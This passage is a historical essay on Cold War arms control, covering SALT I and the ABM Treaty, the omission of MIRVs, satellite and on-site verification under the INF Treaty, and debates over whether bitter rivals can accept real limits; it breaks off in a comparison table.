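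Nixon announced the breakthrough on television on 20 May 1971. The two governments would work on an ABM agreement and, "together with" it, agree "certain measures" on offensive weapons. The wording was so vague that they spent another year arguing about what it meant. The Soviets thought they could finish the ABM agreement before turning to offensive weapons, while the Americans wanted to negotiate both in parallel. Smith noticed at once that the back-channel deal seemed to cover ICBMs but not missiles on submarines. Kissinger travelled secretly to Moscow in April 1972 and settled some of these points, but was still negotiating others after Nixon arrived for the summit in May.

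By then the war in Vietnam had escalated. North Vietnam, which fought with Soviet weapons, began a large offensive at the end of March. On 8 May Nixon announced that American forces were mining the harbour of Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port for Soviet supplies. Brezhnev received Nixon anyway, and they signed the agreements on 26 May.

The Soviet leaders had reasons to put up with the US mining of North Vietnam's harbours. They wanted to settle the status of Berlin and Germany's borders, and they were worried by Nixon's opening to China, which he had visited in February. Kissinger had told Nixon in 1971 that they could "whipsaw" the two communist powers if they played it boldly. Relations between Washington and Moscow were better than in 1962, but the two governments signed limits on their most powerful weapons while the United States was bombing and blockading North Vietnam, a Soviet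 ally.

### What the agreements limited

The main terms were as follows.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ABM sites allowed in 1972 | 2, with 100 interceptors each | 2, with 100 interceptors each |
| ABM sites allowed under the 1974 protocol | 1, at a missile field | 1, around Moscow |
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
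| Maximum submarine launchers, if older launchers were scrapped | 710 | 950 |
| Long-range bombers | No limit | No limit |
| Warheads per missile | No limit | No limit |

The ABM Treaty allowed each country one missile-defence site around its capital and another around a field of missile silos. Each site had to fit within a 150-kilometre radius, and the centres of a country's two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, which kept them from merging into a larger defence. When the two governments cut the limit to one site each in 1974, the United States kept its site at the Grand Forks missile field in North Dakota, but Congress soon closed it, according to the National Security Archive.

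Much of the treaty was meant to stop either side from getting around the limit of 200 interceptors. It banned ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, as well as launchers that could reload rapidly. Each side also agreed not to give ordinary anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop ballistic missiles. New early-warning radars had to be on a country's borders and face outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors across the whole country. The Soviet Union later broke this rule by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk.

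The simpler Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting to build fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, although each could finish those under construction. Each could modernise its missiles, and could add submarine launchers up to its ceiling if it dismantled the same number of older launchers. Neither could convert silos for light missiles into silos for modern heavy ones. Such conversions worried the Americans most because the Soviet SS-9, a heavy missile, carried a huge payload.

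The agreement gave no totals for ICBMs. The figure of 1,618 was an American estimate, according to the official commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Interim Agreement* (2021). The delegations also failed to agree on what counted as a heavy missile, and the Soviets refused to ban mobile ICBMs. The Americans responded to both with unilateral statements of what they would accept, which put the Soviet Union on notice but did not legally bind it.

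### What satellites could count

The two sides mostly limited things that a satellite could photograph. A missile silo takes many months to dig and equip, and the work leaves obvious traces such as excavations, roads and fences. A ballistic missile submarine is too big to hide easily while it is being fitted out, and the large ABM radars were the size of buildings. Satellites passing repeatedly over the same places can therefore count the launchers and detect new ones. Missiles are much harder to count because a country can keep spares in a shed, so the negotiators froze launchers instead.

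The same reasoning explains several details. A bigger missile generally needs a bigger silo, so the parties agreed not to increase the dimensions of their silos by more than 10 to 15 per cent. The Americans wanted to ban mobile ICBMs partly because launchers that move are much harder to count by satellite.

The detection delay, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery, was short compared with the time a cheat would need to gain much. A few extra silos would not have changed the balance between forces of more than a thousand missiles, and building hundreds would have taken years. The United States could therefore accept the freeze without sending inspectors. According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its collection of SALT documents, the White House set up the Verification Panel in July 1969 to study whether the United States could monitor an agreement, and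 the panel met nearly fifty times during the period.

Satellites are useful only if the other side lets them work, so both agreements gave legal protection to "national technical means", the satellites and other equipment each side used to check compliance. Each side agreed not to hide things deliberately from the other's equipment or interfere with it, which ruled out attacking or blinding satellites when they were checking compliance. The Soviet Union, which had shot down an American U-2 spy plane twelve years earlier, was now bound by treaty to leave these American satellites alone.

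The ban on concealment exempted existing construction, assembly and overhaul practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could keep it. This worried American negotiators, who stated that they attached particular importance to the ban where submarines were being fitted out or berthed. The two governments also created the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body where either could raise concerns about suspicious activity or accidental interference with its monitoring.

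### Why they left out multiple warheads

The Interim Agreement did not limit multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to carry several warheads that can each strike a different target. The United States began testing them in 1968. They were a cheap way to overwhelm the defences around Moscow and offset the growing number of Soviet missiles without building more launchers.

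MIRVs also gave an attacker a new advantage. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each silo it destroys. But a missile with eight accurate warheads could destroy four silos, even if the attacker aimed two warheads at each to be safe. MIRVs therefore brought back some of the incentive to strike first that limits on missile defences were supposed to reduce.

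In mid-1969, Gerard Smith warned Nixon's National Security Council that leaving weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels", according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016). That year his agency predicted that the Soviets would be able to put eight warheads on each SS-9 missile by 1978.

In 1970 each government proposed a ban that suited itself. The Americans offered to ban testing and deployment, but required on-site inspection. The Soviets offered to ban production and deployment without inspectors, but to allow testing, which would have let them catch up. Neither side tried very hard to reach a compromise.

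Difficulty with verification does not seem to explain the lack of limits on MIRVs, missiles that carry several independently targeted warheads. Satellites could not see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, but each side could watch the other's flight tests from outside its territory, and no military would rely on a complicated new weapon without testing it in flight. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), reports that the government's advisory committee told the Nixon administration that it could monitor a ban on further tests without on-site inspection. Verification was a much more serious problem for underground nuclear tests than for MIRVs.

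Krepon thinks the main reason was that hardliners in both capitals wanted MIRVs. This seems right for the American side. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, later called MIRVs the only feasible response to the Soviet build-up when many members of Congress were hostile to defence spending. Kissinger similarly said in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the administration was reluctant to give up the one funded programme that could counter the new Soviet missiles. He added that it had doubted the Soviets would soon become accurate enough to threaten American silos.

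It is less clear whether Moscow would have accepted a ban on MIRVs. Kissinger wrote that the Soviets ignored American hints about one. But an American veteran of the talks told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that senior Soviet officials believed their government would have agreed to stop testing MIRVs, even though only the United States had tested them by then. He complained that Kissinger never let the delegation find out. William Hyland, one of Kissinger's aides, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I, but doubted that Nixon could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a ban and tight limits on missile defences.

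The American lead did not last. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and, according to Kieninger, was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its ICBMs. Soviet missiles could lift heavier payloads, so a couple of hundred of them with accurate MIRVs could have destroyed most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions* puts the two countries' combined increase over the next decade at 12,000 warheads. In 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had thought through the implications "of a MIRVed world" more carefully. Krepon finds this disingenuous, since everyone involved had known what would happen.

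The growth in warheads after 1972 weakens the argument that limiting defences would slow the race in offensive weapons. The ABM Treaty removed one reason for MIRVs, the need to overwhelm a large missile defence. But military planners also wanted them for attacking the other side's missiles, and the treaty did not remove that reason. At most, limits on defences made it easier to limit launchers, but they did not make either government want fewer warheads.

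### Parity, cost, Congress and the search for advantage

The timing depended mainly on the two sides having roughly equal arsenals. A freeze in the mid-1960s would have locked in a large American lead. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the United States first proposed talks in December 1966, but the Soviet Union gave no clear answer until May 1968, by which time it was building missiles rapidly. Cameron cites the historian Vladislav Zubok's view that Moscow then wanted to turn its new power into diplomatic standing. Nixon wanted to stop the Soviet build-up before it gave Moscow a large lead.

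Whether the two sides were equal depended on what one counted. The Soviet Union had higher ceilings for missile launchers, while the United States had more bombers and warheads. In June 1972 one of Kissinger's deputies tried to reassure Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads against 3,700 on the Soviet side. The lower American ceilings on launchers were still hard to defend at home. Marshall Wright, an official who handled relations with Congress, expected people to ask why the Soviets could have more. One possible answer was that the Soviet Union had an active missile programme and the United States did not. According to Kieninger, Wright warned that this would convince only the most sophisticated 5 per cent or so of the population. Senator Henry Jackson complained that Nixon had given away too much.

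Both sides also wanted to save money, though cost explains American policy better than Soviet policy, on which the evidence is thinner. Nixon believed that economic difficulties made the Soviet civilian leaders more interested in a deal than their generals were. In the United States, the Vietnam War was expensive and unpopular, and Cameron argues that the backlash against it grew into a wider revolt against military spending. Nixon's ABM programme, Safeguard, became one of the revolt's first targets. Its first stage got through the Senate in August 1969 only because the vice-president broke a 50–50 tie.

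There is unusually good evidence that congressional doubt about missile defence helped bring about the limits, because the Pentagon's negotiating position changed with the mood in the Senate. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American computers and electronics would eventually produce a far better ABM system than the Soviets could build, and they began by insisting on all 12 Safeguard sites. After the 1969 vote, they concluded that Congress would not pay for more than two, so they supported a treaty that would limit the Soviets to a similar number. In April 1970, Washington proposed a limit of one or two sites each, and Moscow immediately accepted in principle.

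That summer the Senate seemed more willing to pay for defences around missile silos. Laird and Packard regretted the offer and demanded four American sites for each Soviet one. The American delegation later reduced the demand to two for one, while the Pentagon moved on to a scheme with thousands of short-range interceptors. Nixon and Kissinger eventually overruled the Pentagon because they thought the Soviets would accept only equal limits. The rivalry and the Pentagon's leaders stayed much the same throughout, but the leaders changed their view of how much missile defence Congress would fund.

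Maurer uses this episode to argue that governments pursue arms control for three purposes. People who seek disarmament want fewer weapons and less power for those who make and promote them. People who seek stability want to limit the weapons that make a first strike attractive. People who seek advantage want limits that hold back a dangerous rival more than their own country. Smith and the State Department wanted the ABM Treaty for stability, while Laird and Packard wanted it for advantage. In the 1980s, supporters of disarmament adopted the treaty as a basis for deep cuts in missiles.

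The people who sought advantage got several things they wanted. The treaty allowed each side to keep testing fixed land-based ABM systems at agreed test sites and to research more exotic ones. It also let either side withdraw on six months' notice, a provision that Smith's camp and the Soviet delegates had thought unnecessary. Laird and Packard could therefore see the treaty as a way to hold the Soviets back until American technology had improved and Congress was more willing to pay for it.

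Nixon's own motives are less clear. On 6 May 1972, two days before he announced the mining of Haiphong, he told Kissinger about SALT, "I couldn't care less about it." But a year earlier he had called it "enormously important", and he often mentioned how much political credit Kennedy had earned from the test ban. Cameron thinks Nixon privately shared many of his conservative critics' doubts about the agreements, but that these were the best terms he could get while Congress opposed new weapons and the Soviets kept building.

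The Pentagon's support for the ABM Treaty complicates one form of the race explanation, in which a government that expects to win has no reason to accept a limit. Laird and Packard expected the United States to win a long competition in missile defence. They accepted a limit because they could not get the money to compete over the next few years and did not expect the limit to be permanent. The United States withdrew in 2002, thirty years after Nixon signed the treaty, and Maurer argues that those who had supported it for advantage had always meant it to end this way.

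## How did the hostility of the early 1980s end in the INF Treaty?

The SALT I agreements did not cover the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing these with a much better missile, the SS-20, and the dispute that followed lasted about ten years. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks in 1983. Only four years later, on 8 December 1987, President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, ended the dispute by signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington. The two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to let each other's inspectors watch.

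### From the SS-20 to the walkout

The SS-20 carried three warheads, while each of the older Soviet missiles carried one. Its crews could also hide it and move it quickly. The State Department's short history in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* puts the SS-20's range at 5,000 kilometres, enough to cover Western Europe and most of Asia.

NATO responded in December 1979 with the dual-track decision. The United States would put 464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe starting in December 1983, and in the meantime it would try to negotiate lower numbers on both sides. According to Brookings (2016), NATO wanted the new missiles as leverage in the talks and, if the talks failed, to fill what it saw as a gap in its range of nuclear responses.

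Moscow at first refused to negotiate unless NATO revoked the decision, but dropped that condition in July 1980. In November 1981, just before formal talks began, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and their predecessors. The Soviets would have had to give up deployed missiles in exchange for the cancellation of planned ones, and critics suspected that Washington had chosen an offer Moscow was bound to refuse. The Soviets instead proposed a ceiling of 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft on each side. They wanted British and French weapons to count towards the Western total and no new American missiles in Europe.

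Neither side moved far in two years. On 23 November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived in Europe, the Soviet delegation walked out.

### The war scare and the return to talks

Relations were already very bad. In March 1983 Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences, some of them in space, against long-range missiles. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. In November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed procedures for using nuclear weapons. Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, writes that Moscow apparently took the exercise for preparations for a real attack. Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were.

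Sokov thinks the period just after a serious crisis can be unusually good for arms control because both sides want to steady the relationship, and he gives 1963 and the mid-1980s as examples. The link between crisis and treaty is weaker in the 1980s. The test ban came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, while the INF Treaty came four years after Able Archer, and the two sides held no INF negotiations in 1984. Fear may have helped bring the Soviets back to negotiations, but it did not determine which terms they would accept.

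The Soviets returned to negotiations even though the American deployments were continuing. In January 1985 the two foreign ministers, George Shultz and Andrei Gromyko, agreed to open parallel talks on intermediate-range missiles, strategic weapons and space defences, and to treat the three subjects as connected. The talks began in March, the month Gorbachev became Soviet leader, but his predecessors had already decided to resume negotiations.

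### Reykjavik and the package

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000, starting with steps that included removing American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe. He and Reagan met in Reykjavik that October and came close to an INF agreement. Each side would have kept 100 warheads on such missiles worldwide, with none in Europe, and the Soviets accepted intrusive on-site inspection in principle.

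But Gorbachev insisted on a single package and would make no agreement on intermediate-range missiles unless Reagan also accepted tight limits on SDI. Reagan refused. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, he complained that the Soviets wanted to confine SDI research to the laboratory and that their package was really meant to kill the programme. The summit ended without an agreement.

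Reagan's position at home then weakened. The Republicans lost the Senate in November 1986, and the Iran–Contra scandal broke over his administration's secret arms sales to Iran and its support for rebels in Nicaragua. In early February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger, visited Moscow and told Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, that the package approach made progress impossible, but Akhromeev defended it.

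Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev drew a different lesson from the visit. In a memorandum to Gorbachev on 25 February, he argued that Reagan was badly weakened and that right-wingers were running his administration, so the Soviet Union would get no agreement in the president's last two years without a major new offer (National Security Archive, 2019). Yakovlev also worried about timing, because the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing, which would damage its image in Europe.

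The Politburo met the next day. According to the minutes in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), Gorbachev said the Geneva talks were reaching a dead end. Gromyko, who had led Soviet diplomacy for decades, suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package, although he thought this would be a step backwards. Everyone who spoke supported the idea, and Gorbachev had probably settled the matter with a few colleagues beforehand. The Soviet Union announced on 28 February that it would sign a separate INF agreement.

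Shultz flew to Moscow in April, although the Senate had passed a resolution urging him not to go because of a spy scandal at the American embassy. He wanted the treaty to cover shorter-range missiles as well, and claimed that the United States had a right to build as many of them as the Soviet Union had. Gorbachev offered to eliminate them on both sides, including the SS-23, a new missile that the Soviets said should fall outside the treaty because it could fly only 400 kilometres. Shultz had no authority to accept. NATO endorsed the idea in June, and in July Gorbachev formally agreed to destroy all intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles, including those in Asia.

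West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles, which carried American warheads, were the last big obstacle. The Soviets wanted the warheads included in the treaty, but the Americans would not negotiate about an ally's weapons. Chancellor Helmut Kohl removed this obstacle on 26 August by promising that West Germany would dismantle the missiles once the superpowers had scrapped theirs.

US senators held up the treaty by demanding the entire negotiating record, but the Senate eventually approved it by 93 votes to 5 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2012). It entered into force on 1 June 1988 and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019.

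| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles destroyed, range above 1,000 km | 677 | 889 |
| Missiles destroyed, range 500 to 1,000 km | 169 | 957 |
| Total destroyed | 846 | 1,846 |
| Sites open to initial inspection | 31 | 130 |

The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The United States had no deployed missiles to remove in the shorter-range class, since the 170 it declared in 1987 were all in storage or otherwise undeployed. A freeze would have left the United States behind, and American negotiators would have rejected it. Going to zero made both sides equal without requiring them to agree on a fair ratio.

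### Why a ban was easier to check than a cap

Under a total ban, a satellite photograph of one SS-20 on a Siberian road would be enough to prove a violation. The Reykjavik formula would have been harder to verify because it allowed each side 100 warheads, which for the Soviet Union meant about 33 SS-20s in Asia. Any missile the Americans photographed could have been one of the legal 33. To show that the Soviets were cheating, they would have had to find 34 at the same time, or tag every legal missile so that an untagged one stood out.

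Keeping some missiles legally also makes it easier to hide illegal ones. Even 33 missiles need trained crews, spare parts, repair depots and occasional test flights, and the same people and depots could maintain a few more. The treaty banned all production and flight-testing of the missiles it covered, so any test would have been a violation, and untested hidden missiles would have become less reliable over time.

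The rules for the three years in which the two sides destroyed their missiles suggest what policing a permanent cap would have involved. Every intermediate-range missile had to be in a listed deployment area, at a listed support facility or in transit between them. A journey could take no more than 25 days. The owner had to report the route within 48 hours of the journey's end, giving the missile's location at least once for every four days of travel. Once no missiles were left, neither side had to do this tracking.

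Hidden missiles were still hard to find after the ban. Inspectors could visit only the sites that the two governments had listed, so finding a missile that the Soviets had stored elsewhere and never declared would have depended on satellites and spies. But hiding a few missiles would have gained the Soviets very little, because they had thousands of legal warheads on longer-range missiles that could hit the same European targets.

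The treaty was hardest to verify where a permitted missile resembled a banned one. It let each side build one type of missile with a stage that looked like a stage of a banned missile but was not interchangeable with it. The Soviets needed this exception for the SS-25, a mobile long-range missile assembled at Votkinsk, near the Urals, in the same factory that had made the SS-20. Two of the most unusual verification measures addressed this overlap. The Americans could station inspectors permanently at the factory gate. Up to six times a year, they could also ask the Soviets to open the garage roofs at a base for long-range mobile missiles and display the missiles to satellites. The Soviets had to do this within six hours of the request and leave the missiles in the open until twelve hours after it.

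### How the inspections worked

Each government first gave the other the number of missiles and launchers at every site, the site's coordinates, the dimensions and weight of each type of missile, and photographs and site plans. In June 1988 the United States declared 2,332 items covered by the treaty, including launchers and support equipment, and the Soviet Union declared 5,439. Both had to update this data every six months.

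In July and August, inspectors checked these lists at all the declared missile sites, in what the treaty called baseline inspections. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency, describes the trip made by the first team, led by Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley of the Marines. Washington gave Moscow at least 16 hours' notice but did not say which site the team would inspect. The ten Americans landed in Moscow on 1 July. After the required four-hour wait, Kelley named an SS-20 base at Rechitsa in Byelorussia, and the Soviets then had nine hours to get the team there.

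The team flew to Byelorussia and went on to the base by bus. The base commander briefed the Americans and gave them a plan of the site. They began their search at about four in the morning and finished in eight hours, though they were allowed 24. Kelley and his Soviet escort signed two copies of a factual report in English and Russian, one for each government. Twenty American teams visited the 130 Soviet sites in this way, including some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

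The treaty's inspection rules let inspectors see what they needed to check compliance and little else. The inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed them to enter any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile, and to post people at the exits to stop anything leaving. But they could only measure the missiles and view them from the outside. If something was unclear, their hosts photographed it with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print. These restrictions reduced the transparency–security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets to a rival.

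After the baseline period, each side could visit the same sites at short notice, including those the other side had reported closed. Each could make up to 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The nine-hour limit applied to these visits too, so a base commander had little time to hide a missile and all its support equipment.

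Continuous monitoring went further by letting each side keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's plants for up to 13 years. The Soviets monitored the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, and the Americans monitored a plant at Votkinsk. Votkinsk had been closed to foreigners, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. The inspectors lived near the plants and watched the gates around the clock.

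All large shipments from the Votkinsk factory had to leave by one gate. The factory had to tell the Americans in advance about any shipment big and heavy enough to be an SS-20 or its longest stage, and say whether it contained a missile. The Americans could weigh and measure the vehicle and use imaging equipment to see inside the missile's canister without opening it. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened to look inside and measure the stages. They could not enter the factory.

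Inspectors also compared the missiles on site with the list they had received and then watched the whole destruction procedure. During the first six months, each side could eliminate up to 100 missiles by launching them. The Soviets destroyed the last of 654 SS-20s in May 1991, which brought the total for both countries to 2,692 missiles. The treaty did not require either country to destroy the warheads, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that they could be adapted for other weapons.

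The INF Treaty allowed far more on-site inspections than any earlier agreement between the two superpowers. Under a 35-nation agreement on military exercises signed in Stockholm in 1986, the participating states carried out a total of five inspections in 1987. The INF Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union the right to more than 340 in its first full year. They also needed permission from other governments for inspections because, as *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains, many of the missiles were in countries that were not parties to the treaty.

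The United States had been asking for on-site inspection for more than thirty years. According to the National Security Archive, Moscow surprised Washington by accepting an American proposal for inspections at any time and place, and was willing to go further than the Americans were. During the Washington summit, Akhromeev proposed that inspectors count the bombs on each bomber under a future treaty on strategic weapons. The American negotiator Paul Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that." Two months later, Shultz told colleagues that they would have to weigh the inspections they wanted against the effect of similar inspections on their own security. Secrecy, a Soviet objection to inspectors in 1963, was increasingly an American objection by 1987.

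### Does political upheaval make agreements possible?

Jane Vaynman, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University who has catalogued arms control agreements back to 1713, treats the INF Treaty as a central case in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). She argues that domestic political volatility, such as a new leader, a change of cabinet or public unrest, makes a state's rivals less sure what it will do, and that this uncertainty can open the way to an agreement. People usually assume almost the opposite, that rivals need to understand each other before they can agree.

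Vaynman argues that a state's response to uncertainty about its rival depends on what it believed before. If a state is almost certain that its rival would cheat, no treaty looks worthwhile. After a change in the rival's politics, the state still distrusts it but sees a real chance that it would comply. The state then does what Vaynman calls "risking": it tries an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring in case its old suspicions were right. When states already expect each other to behave well, uncertainty leads them to "hedge" by writing down an informal understanding and adding light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.

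To illustrate the first path with invented numbers, suppose a state gains 10 points from a treaty if its rival complies and loses 20 if the rival cheats. Having no treaty is worth zero. Inspectors cost money and expose secrets, which lowers the gain to 8, but they catch cheating early, which reduces the loss to 5.

| Chance that the rival cheats (illustration) | Value of a treaty without inspectors | Value of a treaty with inspectors |
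|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | −17 | −3.7 |
| 50 per cent | −5 | +1.5 |
| 10 per cent | +7 | +6.7 |

At 90 per cent, the state is better off with no treaty. At 50 per cent, a treaty is worth signing only with inspectors. At 10 per cent, the drawbacks of having inspectors slightly outweigh the benefits.

American officials were unsure about Gorbachev. Vaynman describes a September 1987 meeting in a Miami hotel where Reagan's advisers argued about how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Two weeks before the signing, Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, predicted that Gorbachev's reforms would only provide a breathing space before Soviet military power grew further. He also thought Gorbachev would accept only cuts that protected existing Soviet advantages. The State Department's analysts were less pessimistic and proved more accurate. In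 an earlier dissertation, Vaynman argues that this kind of doubt allowed negotiators to design a treaty with intrusive monitoring.

This explains why Washington could sign while many of its officials still distrusted Moscow. It does less to explain why an agreement became possible, because the larger change was in what the Soviets would accept. The United States had offered to eliminate these missiles in 1981, when it was quite confident that the Soviet leaders were hostile, so it did not need to doubt Gorbachev's hostility before proposing a deal. It had also demanded on-site inspection for decades.

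Vaynman argues that a change of leader helps on average, even when nobody knows whether the new one is better or worse. The early 1980s fit this claim poorly. Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, Yuri Andropov in February 1984 and Konstantin Chernenko in March 1985, but the first two successions brought no agreement, and the walkout happened under Andropov. It seems more natural to conclude that it mattered a great deal who the new leader was, although two failures don't disprove a claim about averages, and one could argue that Andropov and Chernenko were too familiar to create much doubt.

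The Soviet reaction to Reagan's troubles seems at first to fit her theory better. She cites memoranda from late 1986 in which Gorbachev's advisers tried to work out what the scandal and the election meant. She suggests that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether the United States had become serious about restraint, though she acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce. In his memorandum, Yakovlev also treated American politics as a reason to act, but more because of a deadline than because of uncertainty. He thought that a weak president surrounded by hardliners would not move on his own, and that the Soviet Union had less than two years to tempt him with concessions.

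### Missiles, money, protest and belief

Supporters of NATO's dual-track decision argue more simply that the American missiles forced the Soviets to negotiate seriously. The deployments clearly mattered, because they gave the Soviet Union something to gain from a treaty. The Pershing II could hit Soviet targets within minutes, and the Soviet military supported the treaty largely for this reason. Without the deployments, Moscow would have had little reason to give up the SS-20. It also returned to the talks in 1985 even though the deployments had not stopped, which suggests that it had given up hope of preventing them by staying away.

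However, the American missiles do not by themselves explain the treaty, because the Soviets had walked out of talks over the same missiles in 1983. The missiles were in Europe when Gorbachev insisted on a single package at Reykjavik, and they were still there when he dropped that demand four months later. Nor do they explain why he gave up 957 shorter-range missiles when the United States had deployed none. He told the Politburo that including these missiles would also deal a blow to West Germany's Pershings, but there were only 72 of those. American pressure was probably necessary for the treaty, but Gorbachev could have responded to it in many ways.

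Soviet economic strain is harder to connect to this treaty. Gorbachev and his colleagues had recognised that their economic system was failing, and he wanted to reduce the burden of military competition. But the missiles were already built, and destroying them in front of foreign inspectors would not save much money. In the National Security Archive's account of Yakovlev's memorandum and the Politburo session, the main arguments concerned American politics, the deadlock in Geneva and European opinion. The economy makes more sense as a reason for the much larger deals Gorbachev hoped would follow, above all an agreement to cut strategic weapons by 50 per cent, which he wanted to sign in 1988.

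The peace movements held huge demonstrations in Western Europe but failed in their most immediate aim, which was to stop the deployments in 1983. Public opinion still influenced both governments, and its effect on the Soviet side in February 1987 is fairly well documented. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze repeated Yakovlev's point that the Soviet Union needed to win back trust in Europe after resuming nuclear tests. The White House had reasons to care too, since its own polls that autumn showed that large majorities in Britain, West Germany and Italy viewed Gorbachev more favourably than Reagan. Opinion probably affected the timing of Gorbachev's offer more than its contents.

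The leaders' own beliefs best explain why the cuts went so far. Reagan was a fierce anti-communist who also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. When his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, argued in 1987 for keeping some INF missiles with conventional warheads, Reagan overruled him. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes the treaty as what Moscow salvaged from Gorbachev's abolition plan. It calls the treaty hugely unequal but says Soviet leaders thought it served their country's interests. In July 1987 Gorbachev told the Politburo that even disproportionate cuts were worth making to clear Europe of nuclear weapons, an argument it is hard to imagine Brezhnev or Andropov making.

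These beliefs were not enough, because both men already held them at Reykjavik and left without an agreement. Over the next four months, Gorbachev concluded that he could not stop SDI by making the other agreements depend on it. This did not require him to trust Reagan, and he was still complaining of "American insolence" at the meeting where the Politburo separated the issues. But he had stopped putting Soviet secrecy ahead of almost everything else. In 1963 Khrushchev had chosen to have no agreement on underground tests rather than admit a handful of foreign inspectors. Gorbachev accepted hundreds of inspections, mainly because he had a different idea of what the Soviet Union needed to be safe.

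## Were these real limits between real rivals?

By 1987 Gorbachev had changed Soviet aims so much that the Soviet Union may no longer have been a rival in the sense the race explanation requires. A defender of that explanation could raise a similar doubt about 1963 and 1972, when relations were also better than they had been a few years earlier. The defender could also argue that the governments signed these treaties because doing so meant giving up little that either of them wanted. If at least one of these objections holds for each treaty, the Cold War record provides little evidence about whether bitter rivals can accept serious limits.

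### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray combined the two objections into what he called the arms control paradox. Bauer's *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms* summarises it as the claim that arms control is possible only when countries don't need it. According to Payne's *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2020), Gray started from the idea that political conflict makes countries arm. Enemies have the most to gain from limits, but their hostility leads each to reject any limit that would really hold it back. Political antagonism, Gray wrote, "is the very reason why arms control must fail". When the antagonism fades, the two sides can easily agree, but neither then has much to fear from the other's weapons. In *House of Cards*, Gray applied this argument to both the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the nuclear talks that began in 1969.

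David Trachtenberg, a senior Pentagon official in Trump's first term, updates the argument for Russia and China in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025). He points out that the United States neither wants nor needs arms control treaties with Britain or France. It might want them with Russia and China, but he thinks those countries are trying to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve, so any agreement with them is either impossible or unlikely to serve American interests. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where he is vice-president, similarly warns that hostile states use arms control to gain an advantage.

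Trachtenberg's version is weaker than it looks. He advises the United States against treaties that serve its interests badly, which assumes that rivals can agree to them. That advice could keep a government from signing, but it doesn't show that rivalry makes signing impossible.

The paradox is also hard to test because its defenders can explain away almost any treaty. They can dismiss a treaty signed when relations were bad as unimportant, or treat a treaty's importance as proof that relations were good. A fair test has to judge how hostile relations were separately from how strong the treaty was.

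The political scientists Egel and Vaynman (2021) reply in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that both halves of the paradox are exaggerated. States have signed agreements when relations were good and when they were bad. Each side needs to believe that the other sees some benefit in the deal, but they don't need to trust each other. Agreements made in friendlier times can also become useful later. At the end of the Cold War, for example, European states agreed to exchange military information, and those arrangements continued to reduce risks after relations with Russia worsened. This answers Gray's claim that the limits countries can agree on are unnecessary, because countries signing a treaty don't know how long good relations will last.

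### How hostile were they when they signed?

The table compares the three moments. The warhead totals include short-range weapons, and the Soviet ones are outside estimates.

| | Test ban, August 1963 | SALT I, May 1972 | INF Treaty, December 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent confrontation | Cuban missile crisis, nine months earlier | Mining of Haiphong, 18 days earlier | War scare of 1983, four years earlier |
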